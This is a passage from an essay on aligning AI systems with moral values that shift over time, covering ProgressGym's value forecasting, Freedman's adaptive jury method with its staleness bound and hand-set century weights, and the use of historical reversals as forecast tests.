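The same 15-point error in the middle century now changes the forecast by 120 points, which is more than the whole scale. *ProgressGym* uses preference strengths instead of percentages and limits the weight of extreme values, so its forecasts could not be that far off, but the formula still multiplies errors. Modernising error would make a forecaster predict too little further change, because the past would look too much like the present, and caricature would make it predict too much.

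Forecasting has not clearly improved results so far. On the task that rewards anticipating later centuries, a system that kept up with current values scored highest, at 31.7 out of 45, compared with 31.3 for the equivalent straight-line forecast and 30.1 for the curved one. Under a different training method, the curved forecast did best. The researchers call these results exploratory. The historical models supply the past preferences and the answers used for scoring, so a system that learned a distorted trajectory could do well on a test with the same distortion.

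### Values set by hand

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, updating an AI system after values have changed rather than predicting how they will change. The method describes each person's preferences as a set of weights on a few shared considerations, and a "jury" of these simulated people votes on the system's possible answers. When society changes, developers survey a new group and estimate only their weights, which takes far fewer resources than retraining the whole system.

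To demonstrate this, Freedman simulated people from three centuries and chose their values by hand. Each century has two groups, such as a 75% majority of traditionalists and a 25% minority of reformists in the sixteenth. Averaging the two groups in proportion to their size gives these weights:

| Century | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
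| 16th | 0.63 | −0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| 20th | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 21st | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.07 | −0.21 |

All six averages move in one direction throughout. Freedman says that the numbers reflect a broad assumption about how values changed, and that researchers have validated the six categories across present-day populations but not across time. This is reasonable for showing that the method works, but the juries' votes follow from the chosen weights, so they are not evidence about history. That includes the votes in which the sixteenth- and twentieth-century juries chose the same answer to a question about witchcraft.

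A mistaken history should do less harm here than in a forecast, because the updates come from living people. It could still affect how often developers need to survey them. Freedman proves a limit on how far the jury's values can drift from the population's. Part of that limit comes from jurors who are out of date:

$$\text{staleness}\le\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

In this formula $\omega$ is the number of survey rounds the jury is drawn from, and $\delta$ is the largest change in values between consecutive rounds. With five rounds and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the limit is 0.2. Developers who estimated $\delta$ from a smoothed history would set it too low, because smoothing spreads sudden changes over many years. If opinion then moved as abruptly as it did about Martin Luther King Jr. in 1966, the jury could be much further out of date than they expected.

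### The case for learning from history anyway

Ignoring history would not make an AI system neutral. Freedman imagines that researchers had succeeded in building AI in 1956, given it the values of the time, and used it as widely as people use language models today. If it had never updated, it would have kept spreading those values for decades. Anyone who wants to avoid repeating this with the values of 2026 needs some idea of how quickly values change and what tends to change them, and most of the evidence is in the past.

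Some of that evidence is also good. Statutes, votes and old polls can show where a trajectory stood at particular dates, and dated texts can fill in some of the gaps. Researchers could give a forecasting system the record up to a documented reversal, such as New Jersey's in 1807 or King's falling ratings in 1966, and check whether its forecast included the possibility of a reversal. A system that always predicted that the trend would continue would fail. Researchers would have to make sure that the system hadn't already learned the outcome, which is difficult with current models.

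History may be more useful for finding neglected objections than for predicting where values are going. The Germantown petitioners took a rule their community already accepted and asked why it did not apply to enslaved people, which Hopster calls consistency reasoning. They did not need to predict abolition to do this. *ProgressGym* concedes that extrapolation does not handle new moral concepts well, and also suggests that AI could assist with moral reasoning. An assistant could look for similar inconsistencies in present-day views, and people could judge the arguments on their merits even if the assistant's account of the past was partly wrong.
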